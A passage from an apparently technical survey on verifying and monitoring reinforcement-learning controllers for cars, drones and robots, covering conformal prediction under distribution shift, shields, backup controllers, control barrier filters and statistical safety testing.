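Most of the experiments aimed for only 80%. In one, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft, which had to stay above 60 feet. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data, which gave an estimated shift of 0.142. The version that allowed for the shift reached the intended 80%, but ordinary conformal prediction fell short. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm carried a box past a human inspector and had to limit its speed near the inspector. Moving the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre along each of two axes gave estimated shifts of 0.051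 to 0.076, depending on the method.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to groups of drones, with properties such as "this drone can always reach the ground observer through its neighbours". Lowering the drones' reference speed in a simulator from 6 to 5.9, a change of less than 2%, gave an estimated shift of 0.172 for a property of one drone in a group of five. That shift would have made a 95% guarantee impossible, even with unlimited simulated flights.

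The same study compared three predictors on 100 test flights. The bounds held on 78%, 69% and 87% of the flights, against a target of 70%. The 87% came from the least accurate predictor, whose large errors made the bounds very cautious. A version of the method that also identifies which part of a property may fail was more cautious still, and its bounds held on every flight. With five drones, one form of this version took about 3.1 seconds per flight to calculate the bounds, which is too slow when a drone is about to hit a wall. The basic method took 0.05 seconds.

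All these experiments used a second set of simulated runs as the "real world". The researchers estimated the shift by comparing hundreds of runs from each side. An engineer with 800 real drives could do the same, but could also calibrate directly on those drives and have no shift to correct. The robust version is more useful when there are too few real runs for that, or when engineers want protection against later changes. They then have to choose ε by judgement, and the guarantee depends on how good that choice is. Zhao and colleagues describe ε as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious.

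### Learning the warning signs

A monitor may not need to predict every movement of the agent's surroundings if failures have recognisable early signs. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) train a monitor to recognise these signs from the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward for each action. They run the agent from many starting states and label each episode safe or unsafe. They group states with similar Q-values and record which groups occurred in each episode. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to estimate the probability of a safety violation from these groups. During operation, the monitor updates the estimate as the agent reaches more groups, and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough.

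On two standard test problems, the monitor predicted violations about halfway through the episode, accurately and with few false alarms. That would often leave time for a human driver or an emergency brake to act. The method doesn't need an environment model or access to the agent's training data. As published, it works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and always make the same choice in the same state.

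The monitor learns from labelled episodes, so it can detect only dangers that occurred in them. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the Q-values before a sharp bend are high, and no training episode that includes the bend ends badly. On a real road, the monitor would receive the same high values and raise no alarm. It also has no entry for groups of states that were absent from its training data, so an unfamiliar situation may leave its estimate unchanged. With conformal prediction, the assumption about distribution shift is at least explicit, whereas a learned monitor can fail without violating any stated assumption.

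### Policies that stop when the dynamics have changed

A policy can also be built to detect when its training no longer determines what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that copy an expert, such as a human driver. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the states from the target environment, as in dashcam footage that doesn't record steering commands.

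Many policies may fit the training recordings perfectly. If the recordings were all made on dry roads, for example, the rule "brake at 25 metres" would fit them as well as "brake at 25 metres if the road is dry and at 50 if it is wet". The SeqRejectron algorithm runs one such policy and compares it at every step with a small set of others, the validators. The agent stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. If the agent runs the first rule and the second is a validator, it stops at 50 metres on a wet road, before the first rule has done any harm.

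The algorithm uses the recordings from the target environment to look for a set of validators that nearly always disagrees in time, whichever of the fitting policies is the expert's. A set of at most 20 validators is enough to keep the average share of recordings with a late stop at 5%, regardless of the length of the runs or the number of fitting policies.

The guarantee is that the agent rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the target environment, its cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same stretch. Unlike the bounds in earlier sections, this holds for any change in dynamics, but it assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner considers, or close to one of them. The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so an agent that learns from a reckless driver will drive recklessly too.

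Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table gives the share of the performance gap between the expert and a copy that never stops that this handover closed:

| Task | Change in the target environment | Gap closed | Episodes with a stop in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
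| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of their torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results for large changes, but smaller changes were harder to detect. With the walker's motors at 60% of their torque, or in wind, the method closed only 11 to 14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start, it closed none, because the later states looked like those in training. Choosing the validators with care clearly helped only with the pendulum. Elsewhere, a random selection from the same pool did about as well. Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. On the walker, validators that were near-copies of the main policy closed 16% of the gap instead of 51%.

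Engineers can use the method only if an expert has already operated in the target environment. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the agent stops there, and after a large change the agent may stop in nearly every episode. The guarantee also doesn't account for harm caused by stopping. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

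### What monitors can't check

A monitor can detect a false premise only after the premise has affected something it can measure. In the earlier example of a car that begins to brake 25 metres from an obstacle on a wet road, a model monitor could raise the alarm within a tenth of a second, when the speed has fallen to 19.6 metres per second instead of the predicted 19.2. By then, the car has 23 metres left and needs 48 to stop, so even a prompt and correct alarm comes too late. The alarm would have helped only if the car had tested its brakes gently much earlier or kept a longer distance until it had measured the grip.

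Some of the proof's assumptions concern quantities that no sensor on the car can measure. The proof about two cars assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Until that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, a monitor can confirm only that it hasn't exceeded the limit yet. A monitor can also miss sensor errors. If a radar always reads 10 metres too far, the measured distance still shrinks at the rate that the speeds predict, so every step fits the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to systems whose state is only partly observable, but its monitors still assume a limit on the sensor error. Checking that limit requires a second, independent measurement, such as one from a camera.

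The property may also be impossible to judge from a finite run. One crash refutes "the car never crashes", but no number of safe drives confirms it. An arrival confirms "the car eventually arrives", but no finite run refutes it, since a car that hasn't arrived yet may still do so. Both papers on robust conformal prediction avoid this problem by requiring every property to have a time limit. A cost limit is harder still, because it concerns an average over many drives. A monitor on a single drive can't determine whether the expected number of collisions is below one per thousand drives.

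False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. A monitor that runs 50 times a second and wrongly fails one check in 100,000 interrupts the car about every 33 minutes. If each alarm triggers hard braking, the monitor may cause more collisions from behind than it prevents in front. Engineers can loosen the tolerances to reduce alarms, but then the proof has to cover the wider range, and the controller has to drive more cautiously all the time. They can instead require several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm, which filters out isolated sensor errors but delays every genuine warning.

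## Shields and backup controllers that override the agent

Large networks are hard to verify, and each retraining invalidates earlier proofs about them. Engineers can avoid both problems by leaving the network unverified and verifying a small component that can overrule it. For the car, this could be a program that brakes fully when waiting any longer would make a collision unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such components, notes that verification methods have historically lagged new kinds of controllers by years to decades.

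The proof makes no assumptions about the policy, so it remains valid when engineers retrain or replace the policy. But it depends on a model of the environment. If a program assumes that the car brakes as it would on a dry road, it fails on a wet road whichever policy controls the car, and a monitor that checks the model against real conditions may detect the mismatch too late.

### Switching to a backup controller

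In the Simplex design, the policy normally drives the car, and a verified backup controller takes over when the car is in danger. The backup can be as simple as full braking in a straight line. Engineers first work out the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the backup provably keeps the car safe. At each decision, a program checks whether the car would still be in this region if the policy drove for one more decision period. If not, the backup takes over until the car is well inside the region again. If the car starts in the region and moves as the model assumes, the backup can always keep it safe.

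This works only if the program switches early enough. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the program checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car can travel another 6 metres before it slows. The backup must therefore take over at 31 metres, or slightly earlier if the policy may be accelerating at the time.

A weak backup makes the recoverable region small, which leaves the policy little freedom. For example, a car whose only backup is braking can't use a gap that would be safe if it could also swerve. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarges the region by combining several backups and training an additional one with reinforcement learning.

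*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a Simplex-type design for agents that continue to learn on a real robot. It sets an inner limit below each safety limit, and the backup takes over when the robot reaches one. The gap between the two limits allows for delays in computing, communication and motors. At each takeover, a program builds a simple physical model around the robot's current state and calculates a new backup controller that provably brings the robot back inside the inner limits. The learning agent also trains on recordings of these recoveries.

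The proof assumes a known limit on the difference between the simple model and the robot's real motion. Mao and colleagues say their method assures safety despite "unknown unknowns", but the theorem covers only those whose effect stays below this limit. They acknowledge that the difference may exceed the limit in severe conditions, and add a program that estimates the difference during operation and tries to compensate for it. The theorem also assumes that the takeover happens exactly at an inner limit, but a robot that measures its state at intervals will usually be slightly past it by then.

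The physical test used a single four-legged robot indoors. The agent had trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 metres per second, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 metres per second. Real-DRL kept the robot within its limits on speed and body height, while a policy from an earlier safe-learning method, trained with randomized friction and delays, did not. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the researchers switched the backup off, and the agent still walked safely. With the backup on, the robot also withstood kicks, sudden pushes and a load of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. Plots and videos document these results, but the researchers don't report how many attempts they made, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

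Real-DRL was compared with older override designs only in simulation, on rough ground with unexpected ice. A robot with conventional run-time assurance fell, and one with a neural version of Simplex hit an obstacle. Real-DRL's backup controller completed the course in 55.5 seconds without the agent. Adding the agent cut the time to 45.3 seconds and reduced energy use by 19%.

### Shields that remove unsafe actions

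A Simplex switch replaces the whole controller, but a shield blocks individual actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe action.

To build a shield, engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic and describe the environment as a finite model. The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as a car's destination. A program combines the rule and the model so that every violation becomes an unsafe state. It then works backwards from those states to find all states from which a violation is unavoidable.

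Suppose the model measures distance in car lengths and speed in car lengths per step. At each step the car can speed up by one, hold its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves. It crashes if the distance to a stationary obstacle reaches zero. At distance 1 and speed 2, the car hits the obstacle even if it slows down, so the program marks this state as dangerous. The program also marks distance 3 and speed 3, because slowing down leads to distance 1 and speed 2, and any other action causes a crash at once. It continues until it finds no more dangerous states. At distance 6 and speed 3, holding the speed would lead to distance 3 and speed 3, so the shield removes that action even though the crash would happen two steps after that. Slowing down leads to distance 4 and speed 2, from which the car can still stop.

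If the model includes other drivers, an absolute shield treats them as opponents. It classes a state as dangerous if, whatever the car does, the other drivers could cause a crash through some behaviour the model allows. The guarantee covers all such behaviour, however unlikely or hostile, but the car may be unable to enter a busy road because another driver could always swerve into it.

A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. The step limit is necessary because even a tiny risk at every step almost certainly leads to an accident eventually.

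This rule doesn't limit the risk of a whole run to ε. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, at each of which the agent can take a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. With ε = 0.1, the shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could act harmlessly from then on. An agent that takes the risk every time has a 34% chance of disaster. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be more restrictive. A shield that forbids every risky action can leave the agent with no permitted action.

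In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivered a package past buildings while wind occasionally blew it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. Shields that allowed a risk (ε) of 3% or 5% over 20 steps let it fly between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded agent flew. Agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the strict shield or no shield. The shields used an exact model of the simulated world, so the demonstration is evidence about learning rather than about transfer to reality.

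Shields can handle models with billions of states, but realistic environments may need far more. A shield also can't correct an error in its inputs. A shield that keeps a car out of every state labelled "collision" can still let it hit a lorry that the vision system has classified as open road.

### Changing an action as little as possible

Another design adjusts an unsafe action just enough to make it safe. It relies on a control barrier function h, which, like the barrier certificates described earlier, is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the distance to a line that the robot mustn't cross. The discrete condition is

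$$h(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;\rho\,h(x_k),\qquad 0\le\rho<1 ,$$

where x_k is the state at step k. If h starts at zero or above and every step satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative. The condition also limits how fast the robot may approach the line. At each step, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(x_k,u)\big)\ge\rho\,h(x_k),$$

where u_policy is the action the policy has chosen and f is the environment model's prediction of the next state.

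Suppose the robot can set its speed directly, makes ten decisions a second and is 4 metres from the line, with ρ = 0.95. It must be at least 3.8 metres from the line at the next step, so it may approach at no more than 2 metres per second. If the policy outputs 3 metres per second forwards and 1 sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. One metre from the line, the highest permitted approach speed is 0.5 metres per second. The robot therefore slows down gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would let it continue at full speed and then make it brake hard.

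A car can't set its speed directly, so its barrier function has to include both speed and distance, as the braking rule does. Engineers also have to check that the brakes are strong enough to satisfy the condition in every safe state. If they aren't, the optimization problem will sometimes have no solution.

Now suppose the real value of h after each step can be lower than the model predicts by up to ε. The errors accumulate, but each one shrinks by the factor ρ at every later step, so the guarantee weakens to

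$$h(x_k)\;\ge\;\rho^k h(x_0)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.95 and an error of 1 centimetre per step, the robot could end up 20 centimetres over the line. Engineers can restore the full guarantee by tightening the condition on the prediction:

$$h\big(f(x_k,u)\big)\;\ge\;\rho\,h(x_k)+\varepsilon .$$

The robot then has to stop 20 centimetres before the line, because the condition permits no closer approach. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, prove a similar bound for continuous time. A robot's joints may exceed their speed limits by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in the predicted acceleration. In both cases, engineers need measurements from the real robot to know how large the error can be.

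### A filter tested on drones that imitate spacecraft

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested such a filter on four-rotor drones in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024). In the simulated mission, a spacecraft controlled by a neural network flew around another spacecraft to inspect it. The network had been trained without safety constraints. The filter enforced limits on speed and distance, including a rule that the spacecraft must always be able to brake before touching the other. A drone in a netted laboratory then flew the path at a scale of 1.5 centimetres to the metre.

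The researchers flew six set-ups in which the network and filter received only the simulated spacecraft's state. They then repeated three of them using the drone's measured state as the input. In one set-up, they replaced the network with a controller designed to cause a collision. With simulated inputs, the filter kept the simulated spacecraft at the permitted 10 metres, but the real drone strayed slightly inside that distance because the filter had no information about the drone's deviations. With measured inputs, both the simulated spacecraft and the drone crossed the limit. The filter then held them close to it, since the barrier condition also forces a negative h back towards zero. The filter therefore prevented a head-on collision, but not every violation of the safety rule.

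When the network flew with the filter and simulated inputs, the filter often slowed the spacecraft. The spacecraft used less fuel but didn't inspect every point. With measured inputs, noise made the network's commands erratic, and the drone drifted towards a laboratory wall. The spacecraft filter's model didn't include the wall, so a separate filter based on the drone's own dynamics had to intervene to prevent a collision. Flight tests often have a human safety pilot for the same purpose, as discussed in the section on staged field trials.

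In the flights, the filter broke its own safety rule once it had to rely on real measurements. This supports a weaker conclusion than that of Dunlap and colleagues, who describe the network and filter as robust to real disturbances and expect minor improvements to assure safety in every scenario. They suggest a robust barrier function, which includes a margin for disturbances. For example, if a sensor can overstate the distance by up to 2 metres, engineers can subtract 2 metres from every reading before calculating h. This restores the guarantee only if the sensor error never exceeds 2 metres.

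### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter needs computing power and accurate measurements throughout operation, and it can make a robot overly cautious. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a filter only in training. The filter corrects the policy's unsafe actions in the simulator, while an extra reward term penalises the policy for needing corrections. The policy is meant to learn to choose safe actions by itself so that engineers can remove the filter before deployment.

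They tested this with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random test environments:

| Method used in training | Filter kept in the test | No filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

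Removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term increased its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Without the filter, it did only slightly better than a policy trained with the reward term alone, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. Training with the filter made more of a difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's motion. Without the filter, the policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of environments, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone. With the filter, the policy trained with both still succeeded in 99.0%.

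Yang and colleagues also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when an operator's commands steered it towards them, and it climbed indoor and outdoor stairs. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the method, but climbed up and down with the new policy. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made in any of these tests, so it is unclear how reliably the robot can do these things.

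The guarantee no longer holds if the filter is removed, because the paper's theorem covers a simplified robot whose every action satisfies the barrier condition, and an unfiltered policy may violate that condition. The penalty makes violations less common in the simulator, but the policy still needs the same kind of safety evidence as any other trained network.

The gain is clearest on the stairs, where the barrier function depends on the position of the next step. The simulator provides that position, but the real robot had no terrain sensor and sensed the stairs only through the movements of its own body, so it couldn't have run this filter. Saving computing power is a weaker reason, because a short formula gives the smallest change to an action when the barrier function is simple. Even with many constraints, Muraccioli and colleagues' filter for another humanoid, the Unitree H1, needed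 only about 0.35 milliseconds per decision.

Their results on the H1 also show how much safety learned in training can weaken on a real robot. They used a walking policy whose training had discouraged it from exceeding limits on joint position and motor torque. It broke the torque limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on the robot. Adding a filter reduced violations of all the limits from 10.04 to 0.80 a second on the robot, and to zero in simulation.

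Nearly all of the improvement was in torque. The filter sets the torque, so it can respect the torque limit by commanding less. Joint speed depends on how the real robot moves, and the robot's official description gave its mass wrong by more than 8 kilograms, an error the researchers could only partly correct. Speed violations fell from 1.05 to 0.80 per second with one version of the filter and rose to 1.32 with another. These measurements came from runs of about a minute, and the policy was trained differently from CBF-RL's, so they don't directly test the decision to remove the filter. But they do show that training a policy to respect a limit doesn't ensure that it will respect it on hardware.

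A filter also enforces only the constraints that engineers give it. In a simulated stress test at high walking speed, every run without the filter ended when the H1 robot exceeded a joint limit or collided with itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, no run violated these constraints, but they didn't include keeping balance, and the robot fell over in every run, typically after about 3 seconds.

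Engineers may also need constraints that didn't exist during training, such as a new no-go area around a machine, and can add them to a filter without retraining the policy. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) presents a control framework designed for this purpose. There is little reason to remove a filter unless the robot lacks the sensors or computing power to run it.

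### When no safe action is left

Constraints can conflict, and if no action satisfies them all, the optimization has no solution and the filter returns no action. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, simulated a small satellite that had to point its antenna at a ground station at set times, collect enough solar power and avoid facing certain directions. They add a slack variable to each less important constraint, which lets the filter break that constraint by some amount, with a penalty so large that it does so only when it has no alternative. At least one constraint has no slack variable. In a car, engineers might let the filter leave the lane when that is the only way to avoid hitting someone.

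Slack variables don't help if the most important constraint can't be satisfied even on its own, for instance when a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback in advance for such states, such as braking or taking the least dangerous action available. On uneven simulated ground, the H1's filter failed to find a solution at a rate of about 5% or 11%, depending on the version. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks: resisting the joints' motion, and returning control to the policy with limited torque. The robot stayed up for about the same length of time with either. The guarantee doesn't cover either fallback, so engineers have to judge them by testing.

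### Agents that come to rely on the shield

In the navigation test, the policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected every dangerous action during training, so training did little to discourage the policy from choosing them.

How engineers record the agent's experience can add to the problem. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate, a post-shield brakes instead, and the car avoids a crash. If the learning algorithm credits the good result to accelerating, the agent learns to accelerate in that situation. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield carried out. Penalising the agent for corrections also appears to help, given the 92.7% result in the same test.

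Engineers can check for this reliance by counting interventions. When Mao and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a simulated cart, the backup was rarely active after 50 episodes. The count matters even if the shield is permanent, because real backups sometimes fail. Suppose emergency braking fails to prevent a crash once in every hundred uses because the road is more slippery than the model assumes. A policy that triggers emergency braking once in 10,000 drives will then crash about once per million drives. A retrained policy that triggers it once in ten drives will crash about once per thousand, even though the shield and its proof haven't changed.

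## Statistical tests of safety in the target environment

Shields and backup controllers depend on a model of the environment. Engineers can test safety without such a model by running the policy in the target environment and counting how often it fails.

### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a car collides with probability p on each drive, and the drives are independent. The probability that it completes n drives without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does so, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. This is why the earlier example needed 3,000 drives to bound the collision rate at 1 in 1,000. With 300 collision-free drives the bound is 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One collision in n drives raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 drives.

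Engineers have to fix the number of drives in advance. Suppose they instead drive in batches of 300 and stop after the first batch without a collision. A car with a collision rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing any given batch, but about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 14.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers in the United States. The table gives the distances for 95% confidence. The distance in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement over human drivers if it is real.

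| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

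A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't rely on test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars cause few enough deaths.

Ten years later, one fleet has nearly reached the smallest of the three distances for deaths. Waymo, which operates driverless cars in several American cities, reports over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the human rate in the table, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about three, so even a record without any would barely support a claim about deaths. More common events allow firmer conclusions. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three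 such crashes instead of 58. But this evidence came from cars already driving on public roads without a human driver, so it couldn't have justified the first such drive.

### What a mileage count leaves out

Martyn Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that comparing self-driving cars with human drivers requires both to meet the same range of conditions, equally often. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Their record is therefore weak evidence of their safety on country roads, however many miles it covers.

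The drives also have to be independent, which they aren't if a car makes all 300 on one afternoon in the same weather and traffic. The policy must stay the same too. If engineers update it after 200 million miles, those miles are evidence about the old policy, and the engineers need a further argument to apply that evidence to the new one.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes may go unreported. They also note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match drivers in the next decade.

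The 3/n rule does not account for what engineers knew before the test. A 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation for this omission, since nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. Suppose the collision rate is either negligible or one in a thousand drives. If engineers initially give the higher rate a 1% chance, 3,000 drives without a collision reduce that chance to 0.05%. If they initially give it a 50% chance, the same drives reduce it to just under 5%. Earlier evidence can therefore let engineers conclude much more from a modest number of drives, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as that evidence.

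### Using simulated trials without trusting them

SureSim, the method mentioned earlier for combining simulated and real trials, comes from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025). It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects a large number of easily obtained predictions using a small number of reliable measurements.

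Engineers choose n + N situations from the target environment at random and simulate all of them. They also run n of them, again chosen at random, on the real robot. The estimate of the average real score is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f_i\big)\;+\;\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i ,$$

where Yᵢ is the real score in situation i, fᵢ is the simulated score, and the first n situations are the paired ones. The second term is the average simulated score. The first term, called the rectifier, corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation. If the simulator overstates every score by 0.2, the rectifier is −0.2 and removes the whole error.

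Badithela and colleagues combined real and simulated trials to estimate the real-world performance of a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to do the same with other objects. Attempts were scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). The average score was 0.246 for 60 real objects, 0.188 for their simulated copies and 0.174 for 700 other simulated objects. The average over all 760 simulated objects was 0.175. Adding 0.058, the difference between the averages for the 60 real objects and their simulated copies, gives an estimated real-world average of 0.233.

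Adding simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated a modest saving of over 25% of the real trials needed to get an interval as narrow without simulation. For a second policy, called π₀, the saving was over 20%. Further simulation has a limited effect because the rectifier's uncertainty depends on the number of paired trials. When the researchers raised the number of simulated trials for π₀ to 50,000 by reusing objects, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

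Simulation didn't help in the case mentioned earlier, an easier version of the π₀ task. The real robot's average score was 0.98, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. The differences between paired scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the variance of the real scores (0.014), so the correction added more uncertainty than the simulated trials removed.

Safety tests are likely to have the same problem. A policy that has a collision once in a thousand drives gives the same result on almost every drive, so simulation can narrow the interval only if it predicts which drives will end in a collision. That is much harder than predicting which objects a mediocre robot will drop.

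The guarantee also assumes that the paired and unpaired situations come from the same distribution. The researchers had about 120 real objects and took most of the additional simulated ones from a public collection. In the harder π₀ task, the simulated copies of real objects averaged a score of 0.82, and the additional objects averaged 0.77. The paired trials can't show whether real versions of the additional objects would also have been harder.

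### Learning about a new policy from the old one's records

All these tests run the policy in the target environment. If the policy might be dangerous, engineers need the runs to learn whether it is safe but shouldn't allow them until they know. For example, if a new driving policy has a collision on one drive in twenty, a test can reveal this only through collisions, which will probably happen within a few dozen drives.

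If a baseline policy already works safely in the target environment and sometimes varies its actions at random, engineers can use its records to estimate the safety of a candidate policy that has never run there. This technique, called importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs in which the baseline happened to act as the candidate often would.

Suppose a car chooses between a short and a long gap to the vehicle ahead twice per drive. The baseline chooses the short gap with a probability of 20% each time, and the candidate with 40%. Each short gap in the records therefore has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each long gap 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A drive's weight is the product of the two. Here are the results of 1,000 drives with the baseline:

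| Gaps chosen | Drives | Near misses | Weight | Weighted near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short | 40 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Short, long | 160 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Long, short | 160 | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Long, long | 640 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0 |

The baseline had 26 near misses, a rate of 2.6%. The weighted total is 64, so the candidate would have a near miss on about 6.4% of drives. Engineers have learned this without letting the candidate drive, and they should reject it if the limit is 5%.

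A candidate policy's cost can be estimated from real drives recorded under a baseline policy, by weighting each drive by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the baseline. This requires no model of the other drivers, because their reactions to a given action don't depend on which policy chose it and so cancel out of the ratio. Unlike simulated drives, the recorded drives also differ between Calm Street and Nervous Street, where other drivers swerve when a car drifts sideways. If the baseline sometimes drifts before changing lanes, its records from Nervous Street include these swerves, and a candidate that drifts more often gets a higher estimated cost. But if the baseline never drifts, the records contain no information about drifting, and calculating the weight of a drive that includes it would mean dividing by zero.

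Long runs are a problem even when the two policies are similar. In the example, the average squared weight grows from about 1.6 after two choices to about five billion after 100, so a handful of drives with very large weights determine the estimate.

### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate alone doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used importance sampling to calculate a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected reward. They then built a deployment test on this bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user sets a minimum performance and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records from the baseline policy to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it once. It returns the candidate if the lower bound reaches the minimum and otherwise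 reports no solution.

The split is necessary because the data used to select a policy can't also be used to certify it. Testing even two policies on the same data could double the error rate.

The researchers compared three ways to calculate the bound. One is exact but very cautious. In 100,000 trials on artificial data resembling weighted rewards, it was never wrong, although a 5% error rate was allowed. A bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the records, had an error rate close to 5%, but that rate isn't guaranteed. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the exact method could improve the policy with 900 recorded runs, while the bootstrap needed only 50 in some tests. The researchers also used real data from a large company's online advertising. On each of their three problems, at most 0.6% of tests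 wrongly accepted a policy.

Engineers who keep improving a policy have to repeat the test, and the error probability δ allowed in each test adds up. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. Philip Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

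The version the researchers recommend for repeated use also reuses old test data in later tests. This reduces the need for new data, but earlier test results influence which policies run and therefore which candidates come next, so the exact guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

### A test that engineers can check at any time

Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, trains its candidates in a simulator but tests them only on the baseline's real records. For each recorded run, it calculates the weighted cost

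$$X=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\min\!\big(\rho_{0:t},\,\rho_{\max}\big)\,c_t ,\qquad \rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)} ,$$

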